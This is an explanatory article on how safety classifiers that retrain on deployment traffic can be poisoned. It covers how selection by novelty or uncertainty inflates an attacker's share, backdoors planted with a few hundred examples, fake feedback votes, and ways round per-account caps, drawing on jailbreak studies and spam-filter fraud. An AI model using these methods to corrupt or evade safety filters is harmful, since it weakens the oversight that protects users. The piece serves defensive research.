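# Poisoning of safety classifiers that retrain on their own deployment traffic

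## What a self-updating safety classifier is

A safety classifier is a model that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as allowed or disallowed. Developers also call it a filter or a guard model. It works alongside the main language model and is usually much smaller. When it labels something as disallowed, the system refuses the request, cuts off the answer or hands the conversation to a less capable model.

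A self-updating safety classifier is one that its operator keeps retraining on examples from deployment traffic, meaning the messages, answers and user feedback that a system handles while in public use. New attacks often appear first in this traffic, so retraining on it can help the classifier catch up with them. But anyone with an account can add to the traffic, including people who want the classifier to fail. They can try to poison the classifier by supplying training data meant to change what it learns.

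### Filters, scores and thresholds

An input filter reads the user's message before the main model answers, and an output filter reads the answer as the main model writes it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such filters, built to protect the company's language model, Claude, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's staff first write a constitution, a list of principles that separates allowed from disallowed content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many synthetic prompts and answers for each class. The staff vary these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train both filters on the result and a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor. In a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against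 the model without the filters and 4.4% against the model with them.

A filter of this type does not produce a bare yes or no. It computes a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. Two kinds of error follow. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of disallowed items that it lets through. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 harmless messages and 100 disallowed ones on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible numbers, three choices of threshold might work out like this:

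| Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | False positive rate | Disallowed messages missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 500 | 5% | 3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.1% | 30 | 30% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 spares 90 harmless users and lets 20 more attacks through. At 0.5 (the middle row), the filter blocks 190 messages, 100 of which are harmless. Because there is far more harmless traffic than hostile traffic, even a low false positive rate can fill the set of blocked messages with mistakes. A retraining loop that treats every blocked message as a known attack will train on those mistakes.

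Developers tend to set the false positive rate first and then measure how much protection they can achieve at that rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two steps. A linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute, reads the main model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two raw scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month of shadow deployment on real traffic, from 1 December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is roughly an upper limit on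 the false positive rate.

Anthropic made the opposite trade with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it deliberately set the cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak may get a user into this margin without giving them access to anything dangerous.

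Moving a threshold leaves the classifier's scores unchanged, but retraining changes them, so it can lower or raise both error rates at once.

### Why a fixed filter loses ground

A filter that nobody updates remains as good at the inputs it already handles, but the traffic changes. People look for inputs that it misjudges, and once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it until the filter changes.

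Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025 comes close to a controlled test of this. For seven days Anthropic let anyone try to get a Claude model behind its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and it did not change the classifiers during that time. Nobody got all eight questions answered in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that worked across all the questions. The attack was large, with more than 300,000 chats from the 339 people who each passed at least one question. It was also easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader, which real attackers don't have, told participants whether an answer contained enough detail to count. Anthropic added that in production it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filter and update the classifiers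 if it found a weakness.

More testing found weaknesses that fresh data alone could not have fully fixed. Cunningham and colleagues reported two families of attack on the older pair of filters. One scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text. The other gets the main model to disguise its answer so that the output filter misses it. Such attacks also make the model's answers worse. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% correct to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. But some disguised answers make sense only alongside the question, which the output filter did not read. The fix was an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new design. Two weaknesses are too few to estimate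 the improvement precisely, but the lower rate is consistent with the idea that the old output filter lacked context.

Anthropic used retraining to fix a classifier bypass in June 2026. The US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained a new classifier in less than three weeks and restored the model on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

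### The update loop

The update loop is the repeated cycle of selecting traffic, labelling it, expanding it, training on it and releasing the new classifier.

Selection comes first because there are too many conversations to label them all. A program or a reviewer picks a small share that look informative, such as those that users complained about, those that scored close to the threshold, or, as in the research system AdaptiveGuard, those that look unlike the earlier training data. The selected conversations go to the next stage unlabeled.

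Labelling pairs each conversation with a verdict, allowed or disallowed. The verdict can come from a trained reviewer, users' reports, a stronger model or the filter's own earlier decision. Using a model's labels is already common practice. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, trained their probe on graded labels from another classifier and found that these worked about as well as labels from their synthetic data process.

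Those pairs may include very few real attacks, so many designs add synthetic expansion, in which a language model writes many variants of a real attack captured from traffic (the reference example). The Rapid Response papers, which study filters that adapt after seeing only a few attacks, call this "proliferation". The training stage then receives a much larger set, most of which no user wrote.

Training turns the set into a candidate classifier. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the standard form of the calculation. The learning procedure searches a family of possible classifiers f for the one that minimises

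Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where x is a training example, y is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the label is y. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the classifier is, and λ sets how heavily that counts. Each training example adds one term to the sum. A stranger whose message enters the set once therefore has one term's worth of influence, and if the expansion stage has turned that message into 200 variants, the stranger has 200. The method also relies on the training data resembling the data that the filter will meet later. As Barreno and colleagues point out, attackers can easily break that assumption when they control some of either.

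The operator then releases the candidate, and may have to set a new threshold because the scores have shifted. The cycle repeats on traffic that the new version has helped to shape. Users rephrase what it blocks, and its flags influence which conversations reach a reviewer.

Loops differ in how much of this runs without a person. A fully automatic loop turns traffic into a new classifier without any check. The standard example is the spam filter in Barreno and colleagues' examples, which retrains periodically on new mail. Other loops run by themselves up to a release test. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju outlined one in the October 2026 SecWest talk *Teaching a model to read the attacker's goal*. It releases a new version only if recall (the share of disallowed prompts that the filter catches) holds up and false positives stay within a set limit. Bolloju built it because real attacks arrive too rarely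 and unpredictably to keep a filter effective, so automated agents write the attacks. This also removes the simplest way to poison the loop, since outsiders do not write those examples. If a loop does depend on scarce real attacks, each captured one presumably has more influence on the classifier.

A human-approved loop has at least one human gate, a point where an update cannot go ahead until a person approves it. One company might have staff check every label and then release the classifier automatically, while another might let a model do all the labelling and have an engineer approve the finished classifier. Both could fairly say their loop has human oversight, but a poisoner would face quite different obstacles in each.

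An operator can also change some filters' behaviour without retraining them. An engineer can inspect and remove a blocking rule. Some filters look up stored examples when they judge a new message, and deleting a bad example ends its direct effect. A filter that consults a written policy for each decision changes as soon as somebody edits the policy. Bad training examples are harder to remove because training adjusts a model's weights, and the effect of one example spreads across many of these numbers, where nobody can simply read or delete it. The constitution in Anthropic's design is a readable document, but an edit affects the filter only after staff generate new training data and retrain. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes being able to change the constitution as an advantage, because the researchers could update the safeguards to account for new threats.

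### Poisoning and evasion

Evasion means writing an input that an unchanged classifier misjudges. Every jailbreak in the February 2025 demonstration was an evasion, because Anthropic had frozen the classifiers. Poisoning corrupts the data a classifier is trained on, so it can also change how the classifier judges messages that the attacker never sent.

Evasion and poisoning are more alike when the filter updates itself, because the selection stage is designed to pick out messages such as failed or detected evasions. They still differ in intent. A jailbreak attempt that ends up in the training set gives the operator a useful example, whereas a poisoner sends a message for the effect that training on it will have.

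Barreno and colleagues set out a more general scheme in 2010, with spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind, and it carries over to safety classifiers almost unchanged. They sorted attacks along three lines. Influence separates "causative" attacks, which alter training, from "exploratory" ones, which exploit the classifier as it stands. The type of violation separates attacks on integrity, which get hostile material through, from attacks on availability, which make the system block legitimate use. Specificity separates a targeted attack on one particular input from an indiscriminate attack on a broad class of them. The lines are independent, which gives eight classes in all, although the authors regard each line as a spectrum, specificity above all. Applied to a safety classifier, the first two look like this:

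| | Missed attacks (integrity) | Blocked legitimate use (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on training (poisoning) | Planted examples lead the new version to pass a later attack | Planted examples lead the new version to block ordinary requests |
| No influence on training | A disguised request gets past the current version (evasion) | Text planted in a shared document sets off the current version for whoever uses it |

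A backdoor belongs in the upper left cell. It is a learned weakness that appears only when an input contains a feature the attacker chose, so the filter can behave normally on all other inputs, including those in most tests.

When a filter blocks too much, users abandon it or the operator raises the threshold to quiet the complaints, and then more attacks get through. The availability column is easy to overlook because such a filter looks safe. Barreno and colleagues made the related point that users may lose confidence in a system and give it up when they notice its failures.

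They also specified what a poisoner needs. The operator has to train on the planted messages before the real attack begins, which depends on how messages are selected for training. The attacker may also be unable to choose the labels, for instance when people carefully label the training data by hand. Their formal model goes further and assumes that the learner can somehow get the true label. That is reasonable for a small spam corpus, but much less so for a loop that takes its labels from user votes or another model. The attacker's share of the training data matters as well, and they concentrated on cases where the attacker controls some but not all of it.

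### What developers have published about their own loops

Anthropic's filters have changed often. Anthropic said it switched on a stricter tier of protections for a new model in May 2025 partly because it expected to refine them and wanted to start. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic, says US and British government testers tried several iterations of the classifiers before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. CyberScoop reported that by the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described the filters, and by a factor of two since May.

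It is harder to establish whether users' messages helped produce those improvements. The filters that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 trained on synthetic data. The shadow deployment used real traffic to measure the system, not to train it, and the paper lists data "more representative of production traffic" among ideas for future work. Outsiders' text may still have entered training through red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to attack its system. For one evaluation, the researchers kept only conversations from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training, which implies that other red-teamers' work had.

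Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) is the fullest public account of a single update. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, took comments from internal and external experts, developed new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In Anthropic's testing, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company found that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no false negative rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary. People were involved at several stages, and the post does not mention training on user traffic.

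Other statements link updates to real use more directly. After the July relaunch, Anthropic wrote in a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters that the classifiers might change in response to feedback or to what it learned from their behaviour in real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on criminal and state-linked operations, states that in each case the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

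The most suggestive evidence comes from an October paper, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human reviewers. The researchers write that since June, self-assessment has "helped us improve our other classifiers", so information from live conversations does feed back into Anthropic's filters in some form. This could happen in several ways: the flagged conversations might become training examples, the assessments might serve as labels, or staff might read the flagged cases and then revise a constitution. The first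 two would give an attacker a fairly direct path into training, while the third would require the attacker's influence to pass through a human reader.

OpenAI's statements mostly concern monitoring and enforcement. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, combined with human review. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guidance for outside programmers, says that the company sorts GPT-5 requests by risk, and that organisations which repeatedly reach high levels get a warning and can then lose access. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* credits expert red-teamers with helping to find gaps early and strengthen the full system. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that OpenAI can quickly patch weaknesses it discovers and monitors social media for them.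 OpenAI also uses real traffic in testing, and its evaluation set for ChatGPT agent contained conversations "representative of production data". These sources do not establish whether flagged conversations are later used to train a filter.

Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale could help developers decide how urgently to respond to a bypass, but it does not affect what a filter trains on.

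The most likely sources of information about how automatic these loops are do not disclose it. Anthropic's June and August posts each describe a retrained classifier, but neither gives a retraining schedule, the share of training data that came from users, or who approves a release. The August update was done carefully, but other filters could still be retrained faster and with less supervision. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a poisoner could use a published rule for selecting training data to decide what to send. Anthropic acknowledges that its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is redacted, partly to withhold information that could help attackers. Outside researchers are poorly placed to fill in the rest. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, an evaluation of misuse detectors, reports that the researchers had no access to frontier companies' monitoring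 systems.

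## How conversations are selected for training

The selection stage favours conversations that the filter flagged or classified with low confidence, and conversations unlike those it was trained on. An attacker can write such conversations on purpose, so the attacker's share of the training data can be thousands of times their share of the traffic.

### Random, uncertain and novel conversations

Random selection gives every conversation the same chance of being selected, so on average an attacker's conversations make up the same share of the sample as of the traffic. But it seldom finds anything rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a new jailbreak, nine out of ten random samples of 10,000 will miss it.

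Uncertainty-based selection takes the conversations whose scores lie closest to the boundary between allowed and disallowed. It is the most common method in active learning, where a model helps choose which examples people should label. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, compare three measures of uncertainty. One picks items whose most likely label has the lowest probability, another picks those with the smallest gap between the top two labels, and the third picks those with the highest entropy,

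H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. These measures can disagree when there are many labels. With only two, they rank conversations identically, because each depends only on how close the probability of "disallowed" is to one half. Switching between them would not make a filter's selection any safer.

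Novelty-based selection picks conversations that are far from the filter's training data, whatever score the filter gives them. This can find attacks that the uncertainty measures miss, since a filter may give a confident but wrong score to a message in a format it wasn't trained on.

Operators can also combine methods. OpenAI's recent statements don't make clear whether its filters train on user traffic, but an older paper states that its moderation classifier was trained partly on production data. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues draw a large random sample of production data, mask personal information and score the masked text with the latest classifier. They send some messages for labelling at random and select others from those that scored above a threshold. They then reweight the selection by metadata, in proportion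 to the square root of the sample count, so groups of 10,000 and 100 messages would have weights of 100 and 10. This makes the training data more varied, but it also raises the smaller group's share from about 1% to about 9%, which would benefit an attacker whose messages form a small group of their own.

### How an attacker's share grows

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a week, an attacker sends 2,000 of them, and the retraining loop selects 10,000 for training.

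| How the loop selects 10,000 conversations | Attacker's examples, on average | Attacker's share of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all traffic | 0.2 | 0.002% |
| At random from a pool of 20,000 "novel" conversations, 1,500 of them the attacker's | 750 | 7.5% |
| From the same pool, after a cap of one conversation per account, when the attacker has 50 accounts | 27 | 0.27% |

Selecting from the novel pool multiplies the attacker's share by 3,750. Three-quarters of the attacker's conversations enter that pool, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 of everyone else's. A more discriminating novelty detector would increase the attacker's share further, because it would exclude more ordinary traffic while still admitting the attacker's odd-looking messages.

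The cap in the last row reduces the attacker's part of the pool from 1,500 conversations to 50. If the other 18,500 all come from different accounts, the loop now draws its 10,000 examples from 18,550 conversations, and on average about 27 of them are the attacker's (10,000 × 50 / 18,550). If the loop instead drew its 10,000 first and applied the cap afterwards, nearly all of the attacker's 50 accounts would still have one example in the set.

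A random first stage like OpenAI's also limits the attacker. If the loop drew a million conversations at random and searched only those for novelty, it would find about 200 novel ones. The attacker's share would still be 7.5%, but the number of attacker conversations would fall from 750 to 15. However, the first stage would also discard 99% of the genuine new attacks.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes Pinterest's method for measuring how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The method is a compromise between random and targeted selection that samples risky content more heavily but keeps the estimates unbiased. The usual way to do this is to count an item a tenth as much if it was ten times as likely to be picked. If a training loop applied the same correction, the attacker's expected weight would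 fall back to their share of traffic, but so would the weight of the rare attacks that the loop is supposed to learn from.

### Attacks on active learning

Researchers noticed the weakness of uncertainty-based selection before large language models were in wide use. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, warns that this method helps attackers because it will often select poisoned samples for labelling. In an experiment in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a classifier that always chose the most uncertain samples took in the attacker's samples in every round, and its accuracy fell even though every label was correct. A rule that favoured the most certain samples was barely affected, but it drew too heavily on one class and eventually produced a biased classifier. The 2019 review describes a compromise in which the system randomly picks one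 of several selection rules at each step, so that an attacker cannot prepare for just one.

Zhi and colleagues measured how large the attacker's advantage can be. They took image classifiers that already worked well and gave each a pool of unfamiliar images. They added a faint pattern to a small fraction of the images and adjusted these to make the classifier as uncertain about them as possible. The classifier chose 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, and the labels were always correct. In a test on small photographs with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, random selection picked about 1% of the poisoned images in the first round, while selection by lowest confidence picked 96%.

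After ten rounds, the pattern made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label to 48% of the test images that carried it, compared with 16% under random selection. When the researchers forced every poisoned image into the first round, the figure was 46%, so the selection stage was no longer limiting the attack.

This attack required access to the classifier's weights. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images on a different model, the classifier selected them about as often as it would have by chance. Different models are uncertain about different inputs, so an operator who keeps a filter's weights private has some protection. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) studies outsiders who have little or no access to the model and must both get their images selected and mislead the people who label them.

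Keeping the selection filter private probably helps less when the retraining loop selects novel or flagged conversations. A message in a rare format is likely to count as novel under many filters, and a sender who gets a refusal can infer that the message may have been flagged.

### AdaptiveGuard, a loop that selects by novelty

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows in detail how novelty-based selection works. Yang, Fu and colleagues developed the system after working with the toll-road company Transurban on a customer-service assistant. In a preliminary test, an existing filter, LlamaGuard-8B, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

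AdaptiveGuard's filter is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. The researchers train it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, and use another 17,176 known jailbreaks to teach it to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They then record the average internal representation of the safe prompts and of the unsafe ones. When a new prompt x arrives, the system measures its distance from each average:

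d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

f(x) is the filter's internal representation of the prompt, μ is the average representation for one class, and Σ describes how representations normally vary around their class averages. This formula, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar prompts vary little. The system treats a prompt as novel if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold. In the best-performing version, 99% of the original training prompts fell below the threshold.

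Each novel prompt triggers an update, which trains on that single prompt and takes about 0.6 seconds. The system uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks in ten styles and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe. It found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. They then updated the filter, AdaptiveGuard, on one style at a time and tested it on 50 other jailbreaks in the same style. It needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2, while LlamaGuard had a median of 4 under the same procedure. On ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms) of about 85%, compared with 80% for the updated LlamaGuard-8B.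 In another test, a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten styles in sequence and caught every test jailbreak in each.

The researchers did not test poisoning. They updated the filter only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified, so no false alarms or deliberately misleading examples entered training. Yet the reported figures imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Jailbreaks made up more than half of the test prompts but would be a tiny fraction of real traffic. If the detector flagged 3.5% of 100 million ordinary conversations, it would produce 3.5 million false alarms.

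The paper also doesn't describe any step for checking whether a novel prompt is unsafe before the filter trains on it. If the loop labels every novel prompt unsafe, anyone could teach the filter to block a harmless but unfamiliar kind of text by sending some. AdaptiveGuard's speed would then help the attacker, since a filter that learns to block a real attack from two examples might learn to block harmless text just as fast.

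The published tests would not reveal this problem. The jailbreak tests contain only unsafe prompts, and the ordinary prompts include no harmless text in the new formats. For example, one of the ten styles translates requests into Zulu, and a filter that blocked everything in Zulu would get a perfect score on that test.

### Whether large traffic dilutes the poison

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few hundred bad examples are harmless to a language model when mixed with many good ones. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They also varied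 the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which is closer to what happens when an operator retrains a filter. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They estimated from a fitted curve that an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages on cue at least 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned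 examples, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes.

These results weaken the argument from dilution. The attacker in the illustration gets 750 examples into training in one week, but would need about 24 years to contribute 250 if the loop selected at random. Heavy traffic protects a loop that samples a fixed number of messages at random, because it makes each message less likely to be chosen. It offers much less protection once the attacker's examples are in the training set, where adding more clean conversations might do little to counter them.

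The number 250 is not a general threshold, however. Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors in models that generate text, and their largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters. They did not show that the backdoors would survive the full safety training that developers normally apply later. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably. The number of poisoned examples required also depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. It rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate sixteenfold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in tool-using agents. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and not their share of the training data, but no backdoor worked with fewer than 750.

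Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the false label 7, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. That figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set.

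Clarke and colleagues suggest that, with the poisoned images alone, either the patch or the shape of the digit could have explained the label. The clean images ruled out the shape. In their language-model experiments, the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened it. Ordinary traffic might provide a safety classifier with a similar contrast, although nobody appears to have tested this.

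Dilution still seems to help against attacks that make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much language models' performance on clean text fell when some of their training text was corrupted. The drop grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, so reducing the share reduced the damage. An operator would therefore have reason to track the attacker's share of the training data to assess the risk of broad damage, and the number of the attacker's examples to assess the risk of backdoors.

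### When the attacker cannot choose the labels

Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write the whole training example, which in their fine-tuning experiments meant both the harmful request and the answer that the model should learn to give. Someone who sends messages to a public AI system usually supplies only the input, and the retraining loop assigns the label. If the loop correctly labels a disguised harmful request as disallowed, training on it should help the filter.

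Poisoning can work even when every label is correct. In experiments by Zhi and colleagues, every poisoned image had the right label. The classifier learned to associate the faint pattern in those images with that label, and then misjudged other images that carried the pattern. The equivalent for a filter would be a set of harmless messages that share an unusual feature. The loop would correctly label them as allowed, and the filter might learn to treat the feature as a sign of safety. The same approach could make a filter block too much if a harmless feature appeared mainly in disallowed messages.

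An attacker may not need labels if the classifier also learns from unlabelled data, as in semi-supervised learning. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) manipulated models with malicious unlabelled examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset. In a set of 10,000, that would be 10 examples, fewer than the 27 that get past the account cap in the illustration. Still, an attacker who has to work with correct labels has fewer options than one who can choose them, and Souly and colleagues' numbers do not show how many correctly labelled examples an attacker would need to poison a filter.

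### Limits on each account

Elie Bursztein worked on Google's defences against abuse and had seen spammers try to shift Gmail's filter. His *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply. It suggests either capping the number of examples from each user or giving each user's examples less weight as their number grows.

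A cap is simple, but it discards useful data. One person who tries 200 variations on a jailbreak may be an excellent source of training examples, and a cap of one would keep only one attempt. Decaying weights keep every attempt but give later ones less influence. If each example from an account counts half as much as the one before, their combined weight stays below two full examples, however many messages the account sends. In the illustration, the 750 examples from 50 accounts would have a total weight of about 100, reducing the attacker's share of the training weight from 7.5% to 1.1%.

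Both methods count accounts, so an attacker can get around them by obtaining more accounts. If 1,500 accounts each sent one novel conversation, the cap in the illustration would have no effect, and the attacker would again place 750 examples. Placing 250 examples in a single week would take about 475 accounts. Bursztein reported in 2018 that active black markets already sold accounts and network addresses, and attributed the markets' growth largely to the industry's use of rate limits. A cap on training examples could increase demand in these markets.

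Requiring examples to come from varied sources, such as different networks, regions or account ages, makes a batch of newly created accounts less useful to an attacker. It is less effective against hijacked accounts, which have a real user's history, or compromised home computers, whose addresses look ordinary. Limits on network addresses also affect honest people who share one, for instance at a university. None of these limits stop text that many people copy. If an attacker publishes a prompt and hundreds of curious users try it, the examples come from hundreds of genuine accounts.

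Caps are also weaker if they reset with every update. If the loop keeps its old training data, the attacker with 50 accounts, adding 27 examples a week, would pass 250 examples in the tenth week. A cap of one example per account across the whole training set would limit the same attacker to 50 examples unless they got more accounts.

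## Labels from user reports and votes

If a classifier retrains on labels from user feedback, an attacker can supply the labels as well as the messages. Email providers have long relied on such feedback and spammers have attacked it on a large scale, so there is better evidence of real attacks for this stage than for any other. Nearly all of that evidence comes from spam filters.

### From a click to a label

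Most feedback confirms or disputes something the filter has already decided, and a loop can turn it into a label mechanically:

| What the user does | What the filter had decided | Label the loop might record |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an email in the inbox as spam | Let it through | Spam |
| Moves an email out of the junk folder | Blocked it | Not spam |
| Reports an AI system's answer as harmful | Let it through | Disallowed |
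| Gives an answer a thumbs-up | Let it through | Allowed |
| Appeals against a refusal | Blocked it | Allowed |

People report "spam" far more often than "not spam". Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a sample of reports from a large email provider that contained about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. This imbalance helps spammers, who want their mail labeled "not spam". Adding 30,000 fake votes a day would make up half of the "not spam" reports in that sample, but only 2% of the "spam" reports.

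A provider can learn from user feedback in aggregate instead of turning each click into a label. According to @Scale's *How to utilize user generated feedback to fight spam*, Facebook looked for trends in reports by region, type of content and method of attack, then used what it learned about those attacks in its automated systems.

Votes on AI answers are harder to interpret than votes on email. Someone who marks an email as spam usually didn't want it, but someone who gets a disallowed answer from a chatbot probably asked for it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively to a model's jailbroken answers. A retraining loop that treated approval as a sign of safety would label that conversation as allowed, even if the user never thought about training.

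A thumbs-up also depends on much besides safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how developers improved chatbots already in public use, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer. Users also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Models trained to predict these votes picked up the same biases, so the developers used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

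A system has to interpret written reactions before it can use them as labels. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a "teacher" model wrote 6,506 user reactions and then classified them. It mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval. The latest version of the system first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict, and it doesn't learn from those that aren't.

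Appeals are easier to interpret because they directly concern the filter's decision. But only people the filter has blocked can file one, and that group includes every attacker it caught.

### Spammers who voted for their own mail

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several companies over spam sent to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. Writing for Microsoft in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that, according to the complaint, the accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then allegedly contacted Microsoft, cited the resulting statistics as proof that people wanted the mail, and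 got Microsoft to unblock it.

In that account, the fake votes succeeded by misleading Microsoft's staff. It is less clear whether they also changed what the filter learned. A person who approves a new classifier after looking at user statistics could be misled in the same way.

Mizhen had settled a lawsuit Microsoft filed in 2003 by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail users. No account of how the 2010 case ended seems to be readily available, so its claims remain allegations. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) still advised developers whose filters learned from users to keep the case in mind.

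Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, measured how common it was at a large webmail provider for spammers to control hijacked accounts with bots and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, so the spammers could send from the same network addresses for longer. In four months of voting data, the researchers detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts.

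They found the accounts by clustering, which groups similar items. One account that moves a message out of the junk folder looks like a person correcting a mistake, but thousands of accounts that keep doing this for the same spammers' mail are probably working together. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) explains that coordination is useful to look for because a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network, and criminals find this harder to disguise than a network address.

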